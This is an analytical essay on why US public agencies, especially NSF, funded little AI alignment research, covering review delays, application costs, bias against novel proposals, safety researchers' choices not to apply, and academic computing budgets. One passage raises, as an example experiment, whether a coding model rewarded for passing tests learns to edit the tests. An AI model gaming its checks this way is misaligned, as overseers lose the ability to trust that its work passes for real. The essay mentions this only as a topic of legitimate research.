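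Neither criterion excludes alignment. On merit, her proposal has a clear question and an experiment that could prove her wrong. A sceptical reviewer might still object that the programs have only learned a misleading pattern, a problem robustness researchers already study, and that "goal" is too grand a word for it.

Broader impacts are harder for an alignment researcher to describe. She could write that her work may help people control machines more capable than themselves, but a reviewer who thinks such machines are decades away may see little benefit. If she writes about delivery drones instead, the benefit is obvious, but the project looks like reliability research. A prudent applicant would probably choose the drones, so some alignment research may have won grants under another description.

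She submits the proposal in mid-November 2019. At least three outside experts review it, and a panel meets in late winter to compare it with competing proposals. The panelists might work on computer vision, language, robotics and machine learning theory. NSF aims to answer most applicants within six months, so she hears in about May 2020. Across NSF, 28% of proposals succeeded that fiscal year, though the rate in her programme may have differed.

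If she wins, the grant might start in September 2020. Unless she already has a suitable student, she has to recruit one that winter, and the student will arrive the following September.

| Date | The project | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | She submits the proposal | OpenAI releases the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| May 2020 | NSF decides | OpenAI describes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
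| September 2020 | The grant starts | Outside developers are testing GPT-3 |
| September 2021 | Her new doctoral student arrives | OpenAI has just released Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that writes code |
| November 2022 | The student is in the second year | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | The grant ends, unless NSF extends it | GPT-4 is six months old |

If the panel rejects her, she can apply again in November 2020, which delays every later date by a year. With a 28% chance each time, she would have a 48% chance of winning a grant within two attempts and a 63% chance within three. She would get the third decision in May 2022.

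This timetable was a serious drawback for anyone who wanted to study the newest models. It mattered less for the green-door project, because small programs can still show how unintended goals arise. Other machine learning researchers faced the same delays, yet NSF made about 8,800 AI grants between 2017 and May 2023, according to *Spurring Science*, a study for Georgetown's CSET (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023). The wait may explain why some alignment researchers preferred other funders, but it can't by itself explain why so few of those grants went to alignment.

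### The cost of applying

The professor also has to write the proposal. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who had applied to NSF or two other federal agencies. Lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, and their co-investigators together spent another 55. Professors at large research universities have about 11 to 14 hours a week for research during term, so 116 hours is at least eight weeks of a lead investigator's research time.

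*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) reports that an average proposal in Australian medical research took 34 working days, counting everyone's time. Lead researchers spent 27 days on a new proposal and 21 on a resubmission. The American total of 171 hours is about 21 eight-hour days. The difference may be partly due to length, since the Australian proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, with only nine pages containing the key science. Both studies rely on researchers' memories of how long they had worked.

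Neither study found that people who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to win. Herbert and colleagues also asked researchers with several proposals to rank them, then looked at pairs in which one had succeeded and the other had failed. In 92 of 174 pairs, the researcher had ranked the winning proposal lower, so applicants were no better than chance at predicting which of their own proposals reviewers would choose.

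Because most proposals fail, researchers spend much more time per grant won than per proposal written. Schweiger (2023) found in *Can't We Do Better?* that energy researchers in Austria spent about 50 working days on a new proposal, or about 300 for each one that won. If computer scientists take as long as the American astronomers and psychologists, a 28% success rate implies about 76 working days per NSF grant. That is a lot of work, but reasonable for three years of funding. Some of the work is also useful in itself. In the surveys behind *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, 80% of applicants said that writing an application had helped them refine their thinking.

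Peer review can be faster than this. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health scheme in which applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and got an answer in six to eight weeks. The grants were small, with medians between AU$60,000 and AU$75,000, but they could have paid for a first experiment on alignment. NSF could have designed a similar scheme if it had wanted to attract new applicants.

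### Groups outside universities

Much alignment research took place outside universities, and public grants were harder to get there. NSF's core computer science programmes accepted proposals from American nonprofits that did research, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could probably have applied. To win a grant, it would have needed accounts that satisfied federal rules and a lead researcher whose record impressed a panel of academics. Companies mostly had to use separate schemes for small businesses. A researcher living on a private stipend would have needed an institution to hold the grant.

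Independent nonprofits appear to have rarely won grants. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that companies received 23% of US government AI grants between 2017 and May 2023. Universities received about the same share as in other fields, roughly three-quarters. That leaves at most a few per cent for everyone else, including nonprofits, hospitals and government laboratories. It is unclear how many nonprofits applied.

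Small companies could win AI grants. Of the grant-winning companies with available staff numbers, 78% had 100 employees or fewer. But defence agencies gave an especially large share of their grants to companies, and a small alignment group would have had to persuade these agencies that its work served a military purpose.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

The strongest version of the procedural explanation is that reviewers mark down unfamiliar research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on this. The researchers helped run a competition at an American medical school for research ideas on hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals to each of 142 reviewers, only some of whom worked on these diseases. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10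 without knowing who had written it, which produced 2,130 scores.

To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. For example, a proposal to treat a hormone disorder with a kind of drug that nobody had linked to the disorder would count as novel.

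Reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores. After controls for topic, the applicant's publications and features of the text, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, those with more novelty tended to score higher.

This estimate is less solid than the study's design suggests. The researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, so the most novel proposals may also have been weaker. Without the controls, the gap was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of 2.67 comes from 689 scores, or only around 50 proposals at about 14 scores each, which is few for a statistical model with so many controls. In the same model, each additional figure in a proposal lowers its score by 1.1 points, which is hard to believe.

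Boudreau and colleagues had more confidence in the penalty because it did not shrink when they added further controls. They attributed it to reviewers misjudging ideas outside the framework they know. But they also accepted that very novel research may have worse prospects on average, in which case the lower scores would partly reflect good judgement.

The random assignment gives much firmer evidence on the effect of expertise. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own research about one point lower than those furthest from it, probably because specialists notice more faults. This counts against the worry that reviewers would mark alignment down simply because they did not know the subject. However, everyone involved was a medical researcher and presumably agreed that hormone diseases were a real problem, while reviewers in 2019 may not have thought that about alignment.

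Evidence from actual funding decisions supports the same conclusion about novelty. The European Research Council was founded to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) tested whether it did so, using 8,717 applications from 2007 to 2013. They had no access to the proposals, so they used applicants' earlier papers to estimate their willingness to take risks. An applicant counted as novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was among the most novel 1% in its field. Papers ranked as more novel if they cited pairs of journals that nobody had cited together before, especially journals on distant subjects.

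Applicants with such a paper were less likely to win a grant than those without one, even among applicants who also had a paper among the 1% most cited in their field. The penalty was larger for early-career researchers. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan 2025), adds that it was also larger for those outside the top host institutions. Both findings would have worried a young alignment researcher in Europe. Some early-career applicants who narrowly missed a grant went on to publish less novel work, perhaps because they had concluded that novelty hurt their chances of funding.

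Panels may have done this without disliking new ideas. Each panel judged 100 to 200 applications in the first round and passed about one in five. According to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, the analysis found that panels were so overwhelmed that they took short cuts. One obvious short cut is to look at citations and journal prestige, and novel papers do poorly on both at first.

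A reply in Science|Business argued that the panels generally choose promising projects and creative researchers, and cited a prototype quantum internet that began with the council's grantees. Such successes are weak evidence on this question because they don't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

Studies of other funders found much the same. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) found that scientists in Switzerland who did novel research applied more often to one leading programme but got lower ratings and fewer grants. Veugelers and colleagues also summarise a study of Britain's EPSRC, which found that new and diverse teams, the most likely to do novel research, had less success there.

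Longer and freer grants may help researchers take risks. In a 2011 study that Veugelers and colleagues describe, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, with similar researchers on project grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. The charity funds people rather than projects, for seven years at a time, and does not insist on early results. Its researchers explored more novel subjects and produced more hits and more flops. The freedom may have encouraged them to take risks, but the charity may also have picked people who were already inclined to, and the study could not fully separate these explanations.

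### What carries over to computer science

None of this research is specifically about computer science. The European study covers all fields but counts only journal articles. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the study's measure of novelty would miss much of their work. The British study is more relevant, though it concerns the make-up of teams rather than the content of their proposals.

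It's also unclear whether alignment proposals would have counted as novel, because these measures detect unusual combinations of keywords or journals. The green-door project would probably get an unremarkable score, since it uses reinforcement learning in simulated buildings, as many ordinary projects do. Its purpose is unusual, but a study of keywords can't show how reviewers treat a familiar method when they doubt the problem it is meant to solve.

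Such doubts could hurt a proposal by dividing the panel. Suppose two of five reviewers give it 9 out of 10, and the other three, who find the problem speculative, give it 4. Its average is 6, so it loses to a proposal that everyone gave 7. Veugelers and colleagues suggest that panels that seek consensus may disadvantage risky research in this way. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, which is evidence against the idea in general. Alignment may have been an exception, because experts disagreed about whether advanced AI was worth worrying about.

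Luck almost certainly matters in reviews of alignment proposals too. In the medical experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers explained 19%. Von Hippel and von Hippel cite a large study in which agreement between reviewers was between 0.15 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also report that NSF's reviewers had rated 68% of proposals as worth funding, about three times as many as it could afford. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of what a panel thought of alignment. But if many people had submitted alignment proposals, a few should have been funded by luck.

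### Newcomers and past winners

Few people in a new field have won grants before, so the field suffers if agencies favour past winners. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that 61% of the recipients of US government AI grants between 2017 and May 2023 were repeat recipients. They suggest that a first grant builds a relationship with the agency and lets recipients prove their competence.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI grants were closed to newcomers. Across all fields the figure was 70%, so AI was more open to newcomers than most research. The analysis also identified recipients by the lead investigator's employer, so a young professor's first grant at Berkeley would count as a grant to a repeat recipient. The figure therefore describes which organisations win grants and contains little information about individual newcomers.

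The number of AI grants may have mattered more. It stayed at about 3,200 a year from 2017 to 2022, even as the field attracted more attention, so a new subject could get more grants only if panels funded less of something else.

von Hippel and von Hippel have better evidence on individuals, though from a small sample. Of 35 researchers who had won a grant between 2009 and 2011, 17 won another in 2012. Of 15 who had applied without success in those years, only one did. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But it doesn't prove favouritism, since people who write good proposals will tend to win repeatedly under a perfectly fair system.

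Whatever the cause, newcomers' chances are lower than the overall success rate. If current grant holders take half the money and the overall rate is 20%, everyone else succeeds about 12% of the time. At that rate, the professor's chance of winning within three attempts would be 32% instead of 63%. Early-career faculty had some protection because NSF reserves its CAREER awards for them, but a researcher at an alignment nonprofit would usually not have been eligible.

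### Why procedure is not enough

These obstacles were real, but they would have had to be extremely severe to prevent nearly all alignment grants. If reviewers had disliked alignment enough to halve a proposal's chance of funding, from 28% to 14%, ten independent proposals would still have had a 78% chance of producing at least one grant, and twenty would have had a 95% chance. None of the studies establishes a penalty nearly large enough to shut out a whole subject. Either the bias against alignment was far stronger than the usual bias against novelty, or few people applied.

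Review panels could evidently change their minds, as they did about deep learning. Neural networks were out of fashion for much of the 2000s. After they won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, they quickly became the dominant method in machine learning, and public agencies funded a great deal of research on them. But supporters of deep learning could beat rival methods on a test that everyone accepted. Alignment researchers were mostly warning about systems that did not exist yet, and had no comparable way to convince sceptics.

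NSF programme officers could also fund small exploratory projects without a panel's approval, first under a scheme called SGER and later under its successor, EAGER. In a 2013 evaluation of SGER, summarised by Veugelers and colleagues, Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander found that officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available for it, although a number of the projects had transformative results. An officer who thought alignment was important could have paid for a first study this way, so hostile reviewers can't fully explain the lack of funding at either NSF or DARPA.

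Alignment proposals that panels rejected would be the most direct evidence, but none seem to be public. NSF publishes its awards but keeps rejected proposals confidential.

NSF could settle much of the question by giving researchers confidential access to its files, as the European Research Council did for Veugelers and her colleagues. The researchers could then count the alignment proposals NSF received from 2012 to 2022. If there were only three, panels can't have been the main obstacle. If there were ten and NSF rejected them all, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, since at a 28% success rate all ten would fail only about 4% of the time.

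The reviews would be more informative than the funding decisions. Researchers could compare each alignment proposal's scores with those of other proposals before the same panel, and check whether reviewers had criticised the method, the applicant or the problem. With the decisions alone, they would need about 80 alignment proposals to have a good chance of detecting a halved success rate, and there may never have been that many.

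An experiment could isolate how an applicant's description of the problem affects review scores. Researchers would write two versions of the green-door proposal with identical methods, one about delivery drones and the other about AI systems more capable than people, and send each reviewer one version at random. Any gap between the scores would show how much the alignment version lowers an applicant's score today. The result would be a poor guide to how reviewers scored proposals in 2019, because today's reviewers have used ChatGPT and its successors.

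## Did safety researchers choose not to apply?

Alignment grants were too rare for ordinary reviewer bias to explain, so probably few people applied. The researchers with the most to propose had reasons not to apply. By the early 2020s they could get private money more quickly, many worked outside universities, and some thought government involvement would do harm. People in the field publicly debated these reasons in January 2022, after NSF asked for suggestions about what to fund.

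### The request for topics

NSF's Convergence Accelerator pays teams from several disciplines to turn research into something people can use. Each year it funds at least two subjects, called tracks. On 13 December 2021, NSF asked companies, universities, nonprofits and others to suggest topics for 2023 by 28 February 2022 (NSF 2021). Each submission had to name a pressing social need, the disciplines and organisations that would work on it, and results that a team could deliver within three years. NSF planned to invite up to 12 submitters for further discussion, pay for workshops, and then choose the tracks.

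Replying took far less work than writing a grant proposal and didn't require a university post. But the programme was an awkward fit for alignment because it was aimed at products with identifiable users, and much alignment research concerned systems that nobody had built yet.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, wrote to an AI safety mailing list run by 80,000 Hours. She said that a large group of researchers had coordinated their replies to an earlier request of this kind, and she credited them with NSF's choice of disinformation as a topic for 2021. That choice had brought $9 million in federal grants, some of it for her own research. NSF lists 12 teams in the first phase of that track, so the average would be $750,000 a team. Dori-Hacohen wanted to do the same for AI safety. She argued that even if NSF turned the topic down, its programme managers would have read the replies and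 might take the subject more seriously afterwards.

Evan Murphy (2022), in *Action*, shared her appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He asked willing readers to fill in a short form so that the organisers could coordinate replies before the deadline. He expected some to be nervous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned two months earlier that trying to discuss advanced AI with national security officials could easily backfire. Murphy thought this concern was valid in general but did not apply here, because research grants were unlikely to have much direct effect on policy or regulation.

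### The objections

A forum member called Larks replied that the field did not need the money. At least four major groups were already funding AI safety research. They used well-connected experts to find and assess applicants, kept their forms simple and paid quickly, and a researcher could build a career on support from one of them. Good applicants were so scarce that all of these groups struggled to spend their money. NSF was slow and might still reject an application, so Larks expected many of the best safety researchers to stay with private donors. That would leave the NSF money to academics in related fields who could relabel their existing work as safety research.

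Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, went further and wrote that NSF's involvement was "likely net-negative for the world". He had talked to several people in the field who had taken government money, and he thought they all regretted it because it had distorted their research. He also feared that NSF's interest would attract hostile people. With less confidence, he worried that prestigious research on the dangers of human-level AI might encourage a race to build it.

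Habryka's first point deserves some weight because it draws on the experience of people who had tried public funding. But he offered it as a very rough outline while he was ill, without names or numbers. People who were unhappy with a grant are also more likely to mention it to a sceptic than people who were content. His account shows that some safety researchers had applied for and won government money.

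By Larks's figure, this programme accounted for only $12.5 million of NSF's budget. He could not imagine NSF spending even 2% of that budget, or $170 million, on AI safety in 2023, and he was confident that private donors could fund good proposals on that scale themselves. The programme NSF went on to consider could have paid up to $40 million over three years, or about $13 million a year. That is roughly a sixth of what the three large private donors gave in 2023 by McAleese's figures, and 13 times McAleese's guess for all academic sources. Even this smaller sum would have mattered to university researchers if most of it had gone to alignment.

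Murphy accepted that NSF would waste some of the money but thought a reasonable chance of more good research was worth it. To reduce the waste, he suggested asking NSF to fund only interpretability research of the "circuits" kind, where concrete experiments make a project less likely to drift. He also warned that the glut of private money might not last until 2023.

Murphy judged from the votes and comments that many readers supported the effort and some had concerns. In a saved copy of the thread, Larks's objection has 27 points and Murphy's post has 20, though forum votes are a poor survey. Safety researchers had no common position on government money, so any who chose not to apply made that decision individually.

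### The Berkeley workshop

NSF awarded $93,856 for a workshop at Berkeley on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. Its summary of the award describes the topic as promising but "very sparsely visited" by researchers in engineering and computing. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which relied on gifts from private donors, organised the meeting. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called it CHAI's first government-funded workshop. It is unclear whether Murphy's campaign played any part, since CHAI may well have answered NSF's request independently.

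Fifty-one people from AI, control theory, safety engineering, philosophy, law and other fields attended the workshop on 7–9 October 2022. The organisers wanted a plan for research that would make AI "safe and controllable", according to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*. Stuart Russell, CHAI's director, surveyed ideas for keeping AI systems safe as they become far more capable. Other speakers covered mathematical proof, programming languages for reasoning about probability, and regulation. One discussion question was how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI could not run on them.

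Alignment researchers would have recognised this as alignment research, but the proposal to NSF also covered social media algorithms, robots that work with people, and fair access to AI. CHAI may have added these subjects to please NSF, or it may simply have cared about them, since its students were already publishing on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online.

NSF paid for a second workshop, on the ethical design of AI, led by Louiqa Raschid of the University of Maryland. According to CHAI, NSF would consider the two workshops' reports together and decide whether to open the programme worth up to $40 million. Russell saw the workshops as complementary. The Maryland group would consider which values and design processes an AI system should follow, and the Berkeley group would find ways to build systems that provably followed them.

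Raschid's *C-Accel Track Recommendation* gave NSF less reason to treat the two as a single programme. Her group recommended a separate track on ethical design, concentrated on practical, near-term uses, and set aside "far-future concerns" such as superintelligence. It left formal verification largely to Berkeley, but remarked that provably beneficial systems need a "perhaps implausibly" precise definition of ethical behaviour. DARPA's methods run into the same difficulty when engineers move beyond rules about distance. An official who read both reports would have seen two groups of experts disagree about which problem was urgent and whether one of the proposed solutions could work.

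NSF did not choose AI safety. According to its announcement, it had paid for workshops on eleven ideas, and it selected three topics for 2023: fair access to clean water, chemical sensors, and designs inspired by nature. NSF mentions five workshops that led to these topics. If all five were among the eleven, more than half of the workshops did not lead to a selected topic, so the outcome is weak evidence that NSF disliked alignment research. NSF doesn't seem to have published its reasons. The most likely one is that the winning topics promised things people could soon use, such as water filters and portable sensors, while a team could hardly promise a proof of safety for superhuman AI within three years.

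The episode supports the view that safety researchers had stayed away by choice. NSF gave a CHAI proposal a hearing within ten months of asking for topics, and replying took little effort. NSF had made similar requests for its 2020, 2021 and 2022 tracks, and there seems to be no public sign that safety researchers organised replies to any of them. NSF might have rejected their suggestions each time, but its staff would have heard about alignment three years earlier.

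### When private money was plentiful

The argument from abundant money fits 2021 and 2022 best. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, launched the Future Fund, which soon committed more than $100 million to several causes, including AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some grantees never received the money they had been promised. Habryka had seen no substantial chance that the abundance would change in the next few years, but a large part of it disappeared within ten months. Larks had reasoned that if the big donors ever stopped giving, it would probably be because they had found good arguments against funding AI safety, and hadn't allowed for a donor running out of money.

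Donors had much less to give in the preceding years. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a grant competition for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports nearly 300 applicants for 37 awards worth about $7 million in total. A professor who could apply to either the institute or NSF had good reason to try NSF. About one in eight applicants to the institute succeeded, less than half NSF's overall rate in 2020. The institute's average award was about $190,000 for up to three years, while a small NSF project could receive $500,000.

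About 260 teams that proposed research on AI safety, law or policy also received nothing from the competition. Some of their proposals were presumably weak, and the institute kept $4 million back for later, so a shortage of money was probably not the only reason it rejected them. Even so, if the teams with sound technical ideas never applied to NSF, plentiful private funding can't have been the reason.

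The winners included some of the best-connected people in AI. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Francesca Rossi headed the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Professors of their standing would have known how to apply for public grants. In the funder's announcement, Rossi said that the competition filled a gap among the world's funding programmes. As a new grantee she had reason to praise it, but her remark suggests that she had found no public call that suited the work.

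Some of the winning projects would still have needed little rewriting for an NSF panel, because they addressed recognisable machine learning problems. Dietterich wanted AI systems to detect situations their designers had not foreseen, and then to act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices even when they procrastinate or plan badly, because existing methods assumed that people always choose well. But Benja Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. She would have had more trouble at NSF in 2015, and could easily have defended a decision not to apply there.

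The two centres that most clearly belonged to the field, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both applied for public money from the European Research Council before 2018, when private money was scarce. By 2018 a few organisations, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, had more money than they could use.

### Who was in a position to apply

Researchers who worried about AI safety also held public grants, though usually for broader or different work, as Bostrom did in Europe and Dori-Hacohen did in the United States. The Berkeley award is the clearest exception, because safe AI is central to NSF's summary of the project, but it paid for a meeting rather than research.

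Many others had no post from which to apply. Four of CHAI's doctoral students graduated in the year to May 2023. Adam Gleave went to FAR.ai, a new AI safety research organisation, Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and Paria Rashidinejad took a temporary research post at Berkeley. Only Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, could readily lead an NSF project. By 2025 she had taken part in an NSF workshop on safe AI, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Four people are too few to generalise from, but if most of a field's graduates go to companies and nonprofits, the field will produce few public grant applications even if nobody in it objects to the government.

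A rough calculation suggests how much funding the field could have lost through self-exclusion. Leech's essay put the number of alignment researchers at about 110. Suppose that a fifth of them, or 22 people, could have led an NSF proposal, and that each had submitted one every three years. NSF would have received about seven alignment proposals a year. At a success rate of 28%, about two would have won, for at most $1 million in total. The fifth is a guess, and probably a generous one for the years before 2020. On these numbers, open competitions could have funded only a small alignment programme. A dedicated call would have brought in several times as much, so the field probably lost more by not asking for one than by not applying for ordinary grants.

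### Cause or sensible response

Outsiders can't tell whether a researcher didn't apply because she expected to be rejected or because she didn't need the money. Larks gave both reasons in one paragraph, citing NSF's slow and uncertain decisions and the ease of getting private funding. It was sensible for a researcher with a willing donor not to spend weeks writing an application that would probably fail.

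Many such decisions could keep the field from getting public money. If nobody proposes alignment research, reviewers don't become familiar with it, and programme officers see no demand that would justify a call. Without a call, the next researcher also expects to be rejected. Even a failed application does a little to change this, but it mostly helps later applicants, so individuals have too little reason to apply. Dori-Hacohen relied on the same effect when she argued that replies to NSF would be useful even if it chose another topic.

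In a 2026 LessWrong post, a member of the field urged safety organisations and university researchers to spend much more time on government grants. The writer expected political pressure to make governments open large funds for AI safety soon, without knowing what to support. Well-connected nonprofits would then pick up superficial expertise and apply first, mostly for projects on bias or public education that the writer considered irrelevant or even harmful. Officials would get used to these projects and later find serious alignment proposals strange. The writer therefore wanted alignment researchers to apply early and shape officials' views of what to fund. Under the plan, a colleague who had won European Union funding after an earlier failure would assemble groups of applicants and do most of the writing.

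The appeal gives no example of early applicants setting a funder's lasting preferences. The European Commission's long use of its "trustworthy AI" vocabulary is some indirect support, but officials and their advisers chose that vocabulary, so applicants may have had little to do with it. The effect is probably weaker at NSF because of its outside reviewers and rotating staff. If the argument is right, though, alignment researchers who did not apply before 2023 left other people to decide what agencies meant by safe AI.

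The appeal's timing also weakens the argument, made by the field's members in 2022, that plentiful private money was a reason to ignore NSF. Private funders expected to give many times more in 2026 than they had in 2022, yet the writer thought philanthropy could not pay for all the work worth doing and cited a hope of growing the field ten- or a hundredfold. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, from Coefficient Giving, similarly called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Whether money seems abundant depends on how much research people think it could usefully buy. In 2022 Larks and Habryka thought a shortage of good researchers limited that amount. Public grants to universities might have eased the shortage over several years by training more researchers.

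Self-exclusion therefore explains part of the gap. It accounts well for established researchers in 2021 and 2022, and for the field's failure to lobby NSF in the years just before, but poorly for 2015 to 2017, when private money was scarce and hundreds of teams wanted it.

### What application records would show

NSF's confidential files could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of applications over time.

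| Main reason for not applying | 2015–2017 | 2021–2022 | After FTX's collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money was easier to get | Many applications, especially from people whom donors had rejected | Few | A rise among people who had lost funding |
| Researchers expected rejection | Few | Few | Little change until NSF opened a call |
| Few researchers were eligible | Few, nearly all from professors | Slow growth as students became professors | Little change |

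The most useful starting point would be the Future of Life Institute's list of nearly 300 applicants from 2015. Someone with access to that list and to NSF's records could check how many of the American teams had sent NSF a similar idea before or afterwards. If 50 had, the claim that researchers chose not to apply would be wrong for those years, and the next step would be to look again at NSF's review panels. If only two had, someone could ask the other teams why they didn't, although they would be recalling events from more than ten years ago.

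The period after FTX's collapse is harder to interpret, because a general rise in applications could also have come from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the same month, or from NSF's first call on safe learning-enabled systems, which opened the following year. A fairer test would compare researchers who lost FTX money with similar researchers whose donors kept funding them, since both groups saw ChatGPT and could respond to the same call. If those who lost their funding applied to NSF much more often than the others, private money had probably been keeping them from applying.

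NSF could also release the replies to its 2021 request, with names removed. They would show how many people proposed AI safety, whether Murphy's volunteers followed through, and how popular the subject was compared with water and chemical sensors.

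## Were academic grants too small for the experiments?

Academic grants pay mainly for people, while experiments on frontier models also need computing power, access to the models and skilled engineers. If companies alone could afford all of these, public agencies had little to offer the field.

### What $800,000 buys

Suppose a professor wins a three-year grant of $800,000, well above the $500,000 limit on a small NSF project. The costs in this example are invented but plausible for a large American university. The university charges overheads for buildings and administration, equal to 55% of all other costs except tuition.

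| Item | Assumption | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctoral students | $45,000 a year each in pay and benefits | $270,000 |
| Their tuition | $20,000 a year each | $120,000 |
| The professor's summer salary | $18,000 a year | $54,000 |
| Overheads on pay | 55% | $178,200 |
| Overheads on rented computing | 55% | $63,100 |
| Rented computing | What is left | $114,700 |

About 14% of the grant goes to computing. A small NSF project would not have paid for the professor's team, which costs $622,000 even without computing.

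Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is a common choice. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on language models for scientific research, reports that renting one H100 in September 2026 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist firms and $7 to $11 at the largest cloud companies. At $3 an hour, the professor can afford about 38,000 hours, or about one and a half GPUs running day and night for three years. At $7, she can afford about 16,000 hours.

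Prices may also change during the grant. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40%, which would reduce 38,000 hours to about 27,000. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median posted rent for the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for the H100's generation rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, but that group includes cheaper processors.

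A standard approximation shows how far 38,000 hours will go:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the professor wants to know whether rewarding a coding model for passing tests teaches it to edit the tests. She downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, also called weights, and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model trains on. An H100 GPU performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so by the formula this takes about 30 GPU-hours and costs $90. Reinforcement learning might cost ten times as much, because the model has to write many attempted fixes to the code, but she could still afford more than 100 runs.

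Training a model from scratch costs far more. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long academics would need to reproduce several older models, including the small open Pythia language models. They timed a few training steps on each set of processors and extrapolated. The table uses their H100 estimates for Pythia and the formula for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models.

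| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | What the grant could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model once | 30 | $90 | Over 1,200 runs |
| Train Pythia-1B (1 billion parameters) | 768 | $2,300 | About 50 runs |
| Train Pythia-6.9B | 6,144 | $18,400 | 6 runs |
| Study the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU for a year | 8,760 | $26,300 | 4 studies |
| Keep a 405-billion-parameter model running on 16 GPUs for 100 days | 38,400 | $115,000 | 1 study |
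| Train a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 25 million | $76 million | 0.15% of a run |

The last row roughly matches Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. One of NSF's $20 million AI institutes could have paid for only about a quarter of that training run, even if it had spent its whole budget on GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) puts the doubling time for the training compute of notable AI models at about five months. At that rate, training compute grows nearly 150-fold during a three-year grant.

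An ordinary grant could never have paid to train a frontier model, but it can pay for many experiments on a model someone else has trained. A professor could get more computing from the grant by buying hardware, which universities often exempt from overheads. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four H100s at about $130,000 in 2024. It would provide up to 105,000 GPU-hours over three years if it ran constantly and someone maintained it.

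### What university groups had

Most university researchers don't rent processors. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their universities' own machines, typically one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 41% could not link several machines for a larger job. Two-thirds rated their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. The team recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the survey may over-represent researchers with complaints. About 60% were doctoral students, who may not know everything their departments could pay for.

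In the same study, Khandelwal and colleagues were fairly optimistic about what academics could do with this hardware. Pythia-1B's developers had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal's team found settings that would let a university group reproduce it on four A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, in 18 days instead of the 41 it would take with ordinary settings. They had to test nearly 3,000 configurations to find this out, so academics also lacked knowledge of how to get the most from their machines.

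Research papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that modest hardware is still normal. Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, report that accepted papers on large general models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. The median project in their survey of authors lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running throughout would use about 11,800 GPU-hours, so the professor's grant would cover three such projects. However, these figures come from papers that succeeded, so they leave out researchers who gave up for lack of computing. Hao and colleagues also found that more computing gave papers some advantage in citations but didn't guarantee one. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, a 2026 study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reaches a similar conclusion.

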